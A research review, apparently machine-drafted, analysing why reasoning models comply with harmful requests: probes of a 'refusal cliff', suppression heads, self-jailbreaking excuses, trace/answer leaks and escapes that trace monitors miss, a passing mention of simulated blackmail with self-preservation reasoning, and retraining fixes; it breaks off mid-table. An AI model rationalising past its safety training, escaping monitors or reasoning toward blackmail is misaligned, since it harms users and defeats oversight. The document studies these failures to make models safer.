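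### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. They tested ten reasoning models, including distilled R1 models, QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning. For each, they trained a probe that turns the activations h at a token into a refusal score:

refusal score = σ(wᵀh + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, a wᵀh + b of 2 gives a refusal score of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12.

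The researchers trained the probe only at the last of the tokens that close the trace, immediately before the answer. Half the examples were harmful requests the model had refused, and half were harmless requests it had answered. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. The researchers then applied it to every token of the prompt and trace.

In models that did badly on safety tests, the score for harmful requests rose gradually during the reasoning and levelled off at a high value, then dropped sharply at the closing tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It was larger in the deeper layers. In Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end.

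The plateau was about as high in the poorly aligned models as in better-aligned models from the same family. Yin and colleagues infer that the poorly aligned models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse them, but that something suppresses this intention just before the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often, which fits the high safety scores that Jiang and colleagues got with empty traces.

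#### Attention heads that lower the score

The closing tokens are the same in every response, so any difference between responses at that point must come from earlier text. Attention heads, small components within each layer, carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yin and colleagues therefore passed each head's output through the probe separately to estimate how much that head raised or lowered the refusal score at the cliff.

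A small number of heads, scattered through the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score, and the researchers named them refusal suppression heads. Switching off about 3% of heads, which would be about 31 of the 1,024 in the distilled Llama model, brought harmful compliance below 10% in poorly aligned models. Before the intervention, the distilled Llama model's harmful compliance rate was 32.0% on JailbreakBench and 19.0% on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The distilled Qwen model's rates were 31.2% and 38.0%.

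The result suggests that these heads help cause harmful compliance, but the paper describes no comparison with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. That comparison matters because switching off heads can damage a model in general, and garbled answers would also lower the harmful-compliance rate. Yin and colleagues switched off no more than 3% of heads when generating answers because removing many can make the output collapse. They give no over-refusal rate for the altered models. They acknowledge that the heads may serve other tasks and that a model can partly compensate for missing ones.

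#### Using the cliff to choose training data

Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose examples for safety training. For each example, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the trace from the score on the plateau. They trained the two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest differences, out of 40,000 from WildJailbreak. The table compares harmful compliance after this training and after three alternatives.

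| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| About 21,600 chosen by keyword | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| About 5,600 chosen by Llama Guard | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 chosen by the cliff | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

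Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement with less than 2% of the data. The models still complied two to six times as often as after training on the full set, though Yin and colleagues call the results comparable. Training on fewer examples also harmed other abilities less. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points for the full set.

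The table has no row for 700 randomly chosen examples, so the improvement might have little to do with the cliff. Guo and colleagues restored refusal in a fine-tuned chat model with as few as ten safety examples. If distilled models respond similarly, almost any 700 good examples might have worked.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The probe may detect only harmfulness, not an intention to refuse. Every refused request in its training data was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so a probe that detected only harmfulness could be just as accurate. Yin and colleagues also tested the probe on JailbreakBench and compared the plateau with scores for harmless prompts, but neither check separates the two explanations. Separating them would require harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

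*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of request to study chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. It compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting.

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to harmful ones it refused than to harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model went on to accept or refuse, so accepted harmful instructions were closer to accepted harmless ones. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still go on to answer it.

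Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects by adding a question about whether the user's prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed a harmless instruction's activations along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, either push made the models refuse harmless instructions, so it is not possible to tell from a refusal alone which signal a researcher has changed.

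The harmfulness signal also remained largely intact after fine-tuning that made the models accept harmful instructions. This supports Guo and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning can break the link between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens this link by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

Reblitz-Richardson extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction had a similarity of 0.16 to a refusal direction measured later in the sequence. But when he built both directions at the same token from overlapping sets of examples, their similarity was 0.977. The choice of examples can make two separate signals look like one, and this problem also affects Yin and colleagues' probe. Within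 the trace, the similarity was 0.49, so the refusal signal there still seems to carry considerable information about harm.

Models also differ in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests, using 42 pairs, in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model. Refusal depended mainly on a harm signal, while the model's moral judgments depended on a wider range of moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal depended on the wider range too.

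#### What this means for the cliff

The plateau could be a harmfulness signal that stays high throughout the reasoning, even in a model that was never going to refuse. The probe is also least reliable on the plateau, because Yin and colleagues trained it only at the end of the trace and then applied it to tokens in the middle, where the activations reflect many other things. At the closing tokens, the score probably reflects the coming answer more closely. A model about to comply should score low there, so the difference between poorly and well-aligned models at the end of the trace results partly from the method.

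Under both interpretations, the model recognises harm and complies anyway, but they suggest different fixes. If particular heads suppress an existing intention to refuse, weakening those heads should be enough. If the model recognises harm without forming that intention, training has to create or restore the link between the two. The experiment with the suppression heads favours Yin and colleagues' interpretation, but it needs a comparison with random heads to be convincing.

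### The cliff, the valley and the first token

In the models Ri and colleagues studied, by contrast, the internal difference between responses that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance was large at the first token of the trace, shrank during the reasoning and grew again at the end. They call this the refusal valley. Yang, Yu and colleagues instead found a sharp fall in the refusal signal at the first token.

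| Pattern | What the researchers measured | Start of trace | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal cliff | Score from one fixed probe, on harmful requests | Rising | High | Sharp fall in poorly aligned models |
| Refusal valley | Distance between refused and answered requests | High | Low | High |
| First-token drop | Refusal signal compared with a matching chat model | Sharp fall | Not the focus | Not the focus |

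To calculate the valley, Ri and colleagues divided each trace into 100 positions and computed at each position t:

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / V(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for responses that ended in refusal and compliance, and V is the total variance within the two groups. If the averages are 2 apart and V is 2, J is 2. If V rises to 8 and the averages don't change, J falls to 0.5. Part of the valley could therefore come from a larger V in the middle of the traces, where the tokens differ far more than at the start. A low J does not mean the model has become undecided. Ri and colleagues found that its answers are already quite consistent after a fifth of the trace.

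Ri and colleagues calculated J separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so both groups within the harmful set consist of harmful requests. The valley is therefore less likely than the cliff to reflect harmfulness alone. Harmfulness could still affect the result, since the requests that a model refuses may be the more obviously harmful ones.

The cliff and the valley are compatible because the cliff is a drop in the average refusal score, while the valley is a dip in the difference between the scores of requests the model will refuse and those it will answer. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests. In the middle of the trace, the score might be 0.9 for requests it will refuse and 0.8 for those it will answer, so the average is high (0.82) but the groups differ by only 0.1. If the scores at the end are 0.9 and 0.1, the average falls to 0.26 while the difference grows to 0.8.

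This would also explain how a model can have a valley without a cliff. If the model refuses almost every test request, its average score stays high to the end, even though the few requests it answers become easier to distinguish. Ri and colleagues found the valley in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, which belong to model families where Yin and colleagues saw little or no cliff. The cliff also lies in the tokens that close the reasoning trace, whereas Ri and colleagues stopped measuring at the final token inside it.

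The first-token drop is measured by comparing a distilled model with a chat model. Yang, Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along refusal directions taken from the chat model. On harmful prompts, the distilled model's refusal signal stayed fairly close to the chat model's until the prompt ended, and then the gap widened. Relative to the average size of the signal, the gap grew by 189% for the 8B Llama pair and 100% for the 14B Qwen pair, but only 20% for the 7B Qwen pair.

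Part of the gap probably arises because the chat model is beginning a refusal at that token, while the reasoning model is beginning a trace, usually with a word like "Okay", whether or not it will refuse later. Ri and colleagues compared responses from the same model, so they could find a clear difference at the first token between responses that end in refusal and those that end in compliance, even if the signal is weak in both.

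The drop still seems to affect the answer. When Yang, Yu and colleagues added the refusal direction at the first token, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 7.4% for the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 15.0% for the 7B Qwen model. So a stronger refusal signal at the start can change the answer, even though the model has not yet written its reasoning trace.

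## How a model argues itself into complying

Some reasoning models note in the trace that a request is harmful, then come up with a reason to carry it out. Yong and Bach (2025) call it "self-jailbreaking" when a model reasons its way past its safety training to help with a harmful request, even though the user has tried no trick. The model comes up with the kind of innocent excuse that users often supply to get around refusals in ordinary jailbreaking.

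In one example, a user asked a model for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. Although the prompt didn't mention a security professional, the model reasoned that the user might be one testing the shop's defences, and then answered.

### The recurring excuses

In the four main patterns, a model may suppose that the user is benign, treat the request as hypothetical, think of a good outcome that helping could have, or imagine a legal exception, such as a country where the act is legal. Yong and Bach list educational purposes and fiction as separate types, although both are close to the first two. They sorted 100 self-jailbreaking traces from five models by hand and found that benign users, hypothetical situations and good outcomes were among the most common types, though the mix differed between models.

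The models do not seem to have copied these excuses from their reasoning training. Yong and Bach searched the roughly 1,000 examples used to train s1.1 for typical phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. But a phrase search would miss a more general habit. Worked solutions often include alternative readings of a problem, and a model could learn to reinterpret harmful requests in the same way, though the researchers did not test this.

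### How often it happens

Yong and Bach gave StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts to nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These included three s1.1 models, two distilled R1 models and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Each model had 500 tokens for its reasoning trace. GPT-5 scored the final answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and any score above 1 counted as harmful compliance.

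Harmful compliance was under 5% in the models Yong and Bach started from, and between 60% and 95% in the reasoning models. Roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers contained self-jailbreaking, depending on the model. GPT-5 also labelled the self-jailbreaking, and its labels were fairly reliable. On 250 traces that the researchers had labelled by hand, 93.9% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of all the traces that contained it.

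The compliance rates are high partly because even a score of 2 counts as compliance, and that score describes a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe on a similar scale. The short traces may also have raised the rates, since forcing the distilled R1 models to reason for longer made them somewhat safer.

The before-and-after comparison is more convincing for the s1.1 models, which started from chat models, than for the two distilled R1 models, which did not. The figure of under 5% for the distilled models therefore probably comes from related chat models. Yong and Bach acknowledge a similar problem with Nvidia's Nemotron, which they compared with a chat model even though it started from a distilled R1 model.

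GPT-5 found no self-jailbreaking in the traces that preceded between 40% and 80% of the harmful answers. Yong and Bach suggest that self-jailbreaking explains why an empty trace made the distilled R1 models so much safer, because a model that writes no reasoning cannot argue itself into complying. This can be only part of the explanation, because an empty trace removed nearly all unsafe responses to plain requests, including many that probably involved no self-jailbreaking.

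### Whether the models know the request is harmful

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of the prompts. Yong and Bach conclude that the models could still recognize harmful requests.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions to GPT-5 described self-jailbreaking as a model clearly understanding that a request is harmful but still rationalising an answer, so a high rate of recognition follows partly from the definition. The classification test used only harmful prompts, so a model that called every prompt unsafe would have scored 100%. Asking whether a prompt is safe also directs a model's attention to harm, which an ordinary request does not do.

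The conclusion is still plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that a chat model's internal harmfulness signal remained largely intact after fine-tuning that made the model accept harmful instructions.

### A wider definition and a higher count

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently studied the same problem and also called it self-jailbreak. They divided each trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. They classified an unsafe answer as misidentified harm if the model had not noticed the risk, and as self-jailbreak if it had noticed the risk but later overrode that judgment.

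They used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, with Llama Guard judging the answers and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checking whether the trace had noticed the risk. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from the full DeepSeek-R1. They then sorted the self-jailbreak cases from five models, including R1, into three types:

- **Warning.** The model assumes that adding a warning makes it acceptable to answer. This type made up 57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model.
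- **Benign reframing.** The model reinterprets the user's intent as harmless, for example as educational. This made up 37% to 41%.
- **Logical fallacies.** The model gets tangled in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and draws a wrong conclusion. This made up 2% to 5%.

These shares are much higher than Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, mainly because the definition is wider. It includes a model that writes "this is dangerous, so I will add a warning", even though that model has not argued that the request is harmless. If only benign reframing counted, R1's share would be 41% of 93.7%, or about 38% of its unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

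The two studies' prompts also differ. WildJailbreak contains disguised requests, many of which give an innocent purpose. A model that repeats that purpose has been tricked, and Yong and Bach's definition excludes such cases. In both studies, models often comply after noticing harm, but only Yong and Bach's numbers measure how often a model invents the excuse itself.

### What the sentences in a harmful trace do

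*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence in a reasoning trace by its role. These labels can show where the excuse occurs and how much of the trace it takes up, which a single self-jailbreaking label for the whole trace cannot. The paper covers 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by OpenThinker-7B, two distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B. It includes only traces that an earlier dataset had marked as harmful or partly harmful, so the results describe failures but do not show how common they are.

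Their taxonomy has 16 labels. Ten are for harmful behaviour, such as breaking a harmful task into steps, supplying technical knowledge or planning how to avoid detection. Three are for behaviour that supports safety, such as noting a risk, and three are neutral. Five of the harmful labels cover ways of setting safety aside before or while giving help:

| Label | What the sentence does | Share of sentences | Average per trace |
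|---|---|---|---|
| Intent rationalisation | Gives the user a benign motive | 1.37% | 0.77 |
| Performative safety | Adds a warning but still helps | 1.19% | 0.67 |
| Constraint reframing | Recasts the request as permissible | 1.16% | 0.65 |
| Persona adoption | Takes on a role without the usual limits | 0.71% | 0.40 |
| Refusal suppression | Recognises a need to refuse, then continues | 0.52% | 0.29 |

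Together these five labels cover only 5% of the sentences, compared with 39% for supplying harmful knowledge. They could still be important, because the average trace has almost three such sentences and one could be enough to change its course.

Kakkar and colleagues also found that in 70% of the traces with a harmful step, the five sentences before the first such step contained no mention of a risk and no excuse. About 25% of these traces from the 8B distilled R1 model, and 16% of those from OpenThinker-7B, passed through one of the five behaviours in the table.

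The excuse can also come after the first harmful step, because merely dividing a harmful task into parts counts as a harmful step. In an example that Yong and Bach analyse in detail, s1.1-7B started to break the task down, then wrote that it might be illegal, then assumed an educational purpose. Kakkar and colleagues' method would probably classify this trace as going straight into harmful work, although it contains several excuses.

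These labels cannot show what causes compliance, because some depend on what the model does next. The sentence "this activity is illegal" counts as noting a risk if the model then refuses, and as performative safety if it goes on to help. People agreed well on the labels for 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set. Other models had more trouble, and the best one without special training scored 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that gives all 16 labels equal weight.

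### The proposed mechanism

Yong and Bach propose that self-jailbreaking happens because reasoning training makes a model more willing to comply in general, and the excuses it then writes in its reasoning lead it to represent the request as less harmful. They tested this mainly on s1.1-7B, using directions in activation space.

To find a compliance direction, the researchers gave the Qwen chat model that s1.1-7B was trained from 100 XSTest questions, once with instructions to help with everything and once with instructions to decline everything. The direction is the difference of means between the two kinds of response. They found a perceived-harm direction in the same way, using one instruction to classify every request as unsafe and another to classify every request as safe. The two directions are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

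At the end of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B's activations pointed strongly towards compliance, while the chat model's pointed strongly away from it. The first change is therefore already present when the trace begins.

The evidence about perceived harm at that point is unclear. StrongREJECT prompts registered as safe when the researchers calculated the direction from response tokens, but as unsafe when they calculated it from prompt tokens. Still, both versions showed a similar drop in perceived harm at the self-jailbreaking sentences in the trace they examined.

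#### Replacing the excuse

To test whether the excuses cause the second change, Yong and Bach used 102 self-jailbreaking cases they had annotated by hand. They stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer detected an excuse in it, leaving everything before the sentence unchanged. They then compared how the original sentence and its replacement affected the model's activations.

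| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six types of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harm. Treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance the most, by 4.4, and assuming the user was benign lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1. Imagining a legal exception had the smallest effect on both scores.

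Because the earlier text was identical, the excuse itself must have caused the difference in scores. But the scores don't measure whether the model complies. The researchers calculated them from activations at the end of each sentence, which partly reflect the sentence's topic. A sentence about writing a story could lower the perceived-harm score for that reason alone, even if the model was certain to comply either way.

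#### Restoring perceived harm

In a second test, the researchers let s1.1-7B write its excuse and then pushed its activations towards perceived harm. Without the push, about 90% of its answers scored 3, which means they accurately outlined how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as the push got stronger. In one case, it had just supposed that the user was curious or writing a story, but after the push it wrote that the user might be planning something illegal, and refused.

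This is good evidence that perceived harm can still affect the answer after an excuse, but weaker evidence that the excuse led to compliance by lowering perceived harm. The same push might have produced a refusal without any excuse. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, pushing along a harmfulness direction made chat models refuse even harmless instructions.

### Does the excuse cause the compliance?

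Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance in a trace had no significant effect on the answer. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yong and Bach's results, because the two teams measured different things. If a model would comply 97% of the time before an excuse and 99% after it, the excuse could change the internal scores a good deal but hardly change the outcome. Many of s1.1-7B's cases may be like this, since the model complied with 80.2% of StrongREJECT prompts and leaned towards compliance before it wrote anything.

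Ri and colleagues measured answers, which matter most for safety, but their test would miss an excuse that changes the answer only through the reasoning that follows it. They also counted every change of stance, on both harmless and harmful prompts, and did not examine excuses separately. None of their four models was among the nine that Yong and Bach tested.

A more direct test would replace the excuse, let the model finish its trace and answer many times, and compare how often it complied with and without the excuse. *Thought Branches* describes such a test for simulated blackmail. When the researchers removed an idea from a trace, the model often wrote it again later, so they kept regenerating until it was gone. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Yong and Bach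 replaced one sentence at a time, but their detailed example contains five self-jailbreaking sentences, so removing one could leave the final answer unchanged even if the excuses together caused it.

#### Excuses that follow the behaviour

A model can write a justification for a choice that its reasoning did not produce. In the tool-use experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Normally, the model explained that it could not play music. When the researchers steered its activations towards using a tool, it noted that the tool did not fit the request, found a reason to use it anyway and set the volume to 100. The steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so it may have shaped the reasoning as well as the choice.

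Training can have a similar effect. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded Llama 3 8B Instruct for complying with harmful requests, then tested it with written principles for avoiding harm. As training went on, the reward led the model to break the principles more often, and its traces contained more strained arguments for doing so. The same thing happened when the training conflicted with the principles over something harmless, such as whether to recommend a small reward now or a larger one later.

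Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, and distinguish it from cases where the trace misreports how the model reached its answer. A trace can accurately record reasoning that was biased towards one conclusion from the start. An excuse could therefore be a real step towards an answer, even if the model was already inclined to give it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide the clearest evidence that a model can comply with a harmful request without first making an excuse. They trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering disguised harmful requests. After this training, all of them gave harmful answers at about the same rate. The versions trained on the rules reasoned that the rules did not apply before 92%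 of their harmful answers, for example because a weapon was only small. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers, and it often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

The training on rules slowed the rise in harmful answers, but they rose about as slowly in a version trained without the rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that excuses appear when a model's behaviour conflicts with rules it has learned, and that compliance does not depend on the excuses. This would also fit the s1.1 models, which began as chat models trained to refuse and then became more compliant.

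#### Evidence that the text matters

Yang, Meier and colleagues gave a distilled Llama model rewritten traces and found that the text of a trace can change the outcome, but nobody checked whether those traces contained excuses. Yong and Bach also report that self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B can weaken refusal in other models.

Some apparent changes of mind in a reasoning trace also match changes inside the model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on knowledge and science questions. On easy questions, a probe could often identify the final answer long before it appeared in the trace. But backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's belief. None of the questions involved harmful requests, so the pattern may not hold for the excuses a model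 gives for complying with them.

Most likely, an excuse can make a model comply in a close case, but more often it accompanies a tendency to comply that reasoning training had already strengthened. How often excuses change the outcome is unknown, because neither Yong and Bach nor Ri and colleagues measured how replacing an excuse changes the final answer after the model has finished reasoning.

### Repairing the model

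If the excuses partly cause the harmful answers, correcting them should make a model safer. Mao and colleagues tried this with a training method called Chain-of-Guardrail. They collected 15,000 harmful prompts, had a model reason about them, and identified the type of self-jailbreak in each trace. In one version, the model rewrote the faulty analysis and plan. In the other, it kept the original reasoning and added a passage that checked and corrected it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the corrected traces.

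For Qwen3-32B, the rewriting version cut harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%, and the checking version cut it to 8.8%. On AIME 2024, the model scored 81.7% before training, 82.1% after the rewriting version and 77.1% after the checking version. The main results do not include over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from the model refusing more requests in general.

In the checking version, Mao and colleagues normally leave the original faulty reasoning out of the training target, so the model sees that text but does not learn to write it. When they included it for Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak was 22.4% instead of 8.0%. Learning to imitate the faulty reasoning evidently undid much of the benefit, even though every example ended with a correction.

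Yong and Bach's repair needed far less data and did not target particular excuses. They mixed examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 traces that reason about written safety policies, into s1.1's training data and retrained the model, starting from the original Qwen chat model. Adding only 50 safety examples cut harmful compliance on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9% without lowering scores in mathematics and science. The same method reduced harmful compliance from 81.7% to 8.1% in a Llama model they had trained on s1.1's data.

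The repair worked less well on disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, harmful compliance fell from 90.7% to 19.7% for the Qwen-based model and from 94.1% to 24.6% for the Llama-based one. Training on all of STAR-1 gave a similar result, 21.4%, so the training probably needs disguised examples rather than more plain ones. Yong and Bach did not test whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests.

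About 37% of the repaired Qwen model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace, but its compliance score had dropped, and it refused anyway. In the printed example, the model was asked how to write a computer virus, considered explaining the history of such viruses, then decided to refuse. It could just as well have been looking for a harmless way to help, so 37% may be too high. If even some of these traces contain real excuses, a model can argue for complying and still refuse.

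## Harmful content in the reasoning behind a safe answer

A model can work out in its trace how to do something dangerous and still refuse in its final answer. In one example from *Chain of Risk*, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B, an open reasoning model, how to poison somebody's food. In its trace, the model went through types of poison and ways to avoid detection before deciding to refuse. In its final answer, it declined to help and suggested contacting emergency services. A test of only the final answer would count this response as safe.

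### Who can read the trace

Anyone who downloads an open model can read its traces in full. Companies may also store traces in logs or pass them to other programs, so harmful content in a trace can spread even when the answer is a refusal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that these open models' traces can contain language that does not reflect the company's safety policies. It tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise traces before showing them to users.

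If a company shows users only a summary of the reasoning, as with o1, they may never see harmful content in the reasoning itself. A harmful trace then does little direct damage unless the summary repeats the harmful content or someone obtains the logs. The trace can still be a warning sign for the developer, because a model that nearly complied once may comply when given the same prompt again.

### Leaks and escapes

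*Chain of Risk* sorts responses into four types:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe trace** | Safe | Escape |
| **Unsafe trace** | Leak | Unsafe |

Jiang and colleagues had already divided responses this way, without using these names. They used Llama Guard to classify the trace and the answer separately in responses from the full R1 and its six distilled models.

| Type | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
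|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Leak | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Escape | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT's plain requests, 63.5% of the answers were safe: 41.1% followed a safe reasoning trace and 22.4% followed an unsafe one. About 35% of the safe answers (22.4 / 63.5) therefore followed an unsafe trace.

Unsafe answers were also far more common after unsafe traces (61%) than after safe ones (4%). Some of this difference probably comes from combining results from seven models. The smallest models are likely to write more unsafe traces and more unsafe answers than the full R1, which would make the two correlated even if they were unrelated within each model.

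Leaks were less common on WildJailbreak's disguised requests than on StrongREJECT, but escapes were almost four times as common, with 12% of safe traces leading to an unsafe answer. A monitor that read only the traces would have missed these escapes, which made up 15% of all unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, compared with 5% on StrongREJECT.

When a harmful request is disguised, the trace can stay harmless for a while. In another example from *Chain of Risk*, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The trace contained notes on the game's setting and possible items sorted into categories. The answer then gave instructions for making real weapons.

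The trace can still reveal the model's plan when an escape occurs. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe a response to a harmful request framed as academic research. In the trace, the model planned to write simulated material while avoiding anything actually harmful, but its answer contained messages encouraging self-harm. A guard model labelled the trace harmless but also recorded that it contained no refusal. A reader of the trace could have seen that the model was about to help before any harmful text appeared.

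#### How often trace and answer disagree

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured leaks and escapes as a single rate of disagreement. They tested five open models on StrongREJECT and on 500 harmful prompts from SafeChain, a collection by Jiang and colleagues.

| Model | StrongREJECT | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5, 14B | 26.2% | 20.2% |
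| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4, 8B | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen3, 8B | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 5.8% |

These rates probably leave out many leaks because the researchers counted a trace as safe if a guard model passed it or if even one sentence cited the harm as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. The trace about poisoned food would probably count as safe, since it ended with a decision to refuse. GPT-OSS-20B's 0% on StrongREJECT therefore does not prove that its traces contained nothing harmful.

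### Fifteen models and 41,000 prompts

*Chain of Risk* covers 15 models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. Each responded to about 41,000 prompts from seven public collections, which range from ordinary conversations to disguised harmful requests. Two language models scored every reasoning trace and answer on 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. Scores ran from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (a severe violation), and the researchers averaged the two judges' scores.

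On average, traces scored worse than answers in every model, but the differences were small. The largest was 0.028 points, for Gemini Pro 3.1, whose traces averaged 1.047 and answers 1.019. Averaging over 20 principles makes severe cases hard to see. A trace that scored 5, the worst possible, on one principle and 1, the best, on the other 19 would average (5 + 19) / 20 = 1.2.

The researchers therefore also counted severe cases, calling a trace or answer unsafe if it scored at least 4 on any principle. The table gives leaks and escapes as shares of all responses.

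| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 0.76% | 0.36% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
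| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Leaks range from about 8 in 41,000 responses for GPT-OSS-20B to about 1,250 for DeepMath-Zero-7B. Six of the models, including both Claude models, had more escapes than leaks. For the Claude models the difference is only about a dozen responses, so it means little, but it suggests that leaks are not more common than escapes in every model.

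GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest leaks but the second-largest average gap between traces and answers, at 0.022 points. Its traces must often have had slight problems but almost never severe ones. This may be because the model discusses safety rules in its traces, and the judges raised their scores slightly whenever a trace described the harm the model was about to refuse.

Leaks were much rarer here than in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Many of the prompts were milder, and the threshold for an unsafe trace was probably stricter. When the weaker models failed, they also tended to produce both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer. On 2,000 further prompts from the same collections, the 7B distilled Qwen model wrote 354 unsafe traces and 360 unsafe answers. Since leaks and escapes were both below 1% on the main set, most of those failures probably involved both.

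The two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, were also among the 15 models, so each graded some of its own output, which could have favoured them. Gemini Flash 3 had the smallest average gap, at 0.0017 points.

### How much of a trace is harmful

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, measured what share of each reasoning trace was harmful. A single label for the whole trace would not distinguish one harmful sentence from a page of harmful instructions. The researchers gave 19 reasoning models 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. GPT-4o then divided each trace into short passages and labelled them by purpose, such as working out what the user wants, flagging a violation, moving towards a safe alternative or providing harmful content. Human annotators agreed with 89.4% of these labels.

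The table shows the average share of a trace's tokens that are in harmful passages, and the average share in passages that flagged a violation or moved towards a safe alternative.

| Model | Harmful | Flagging or redirecting |
|---|---|---|
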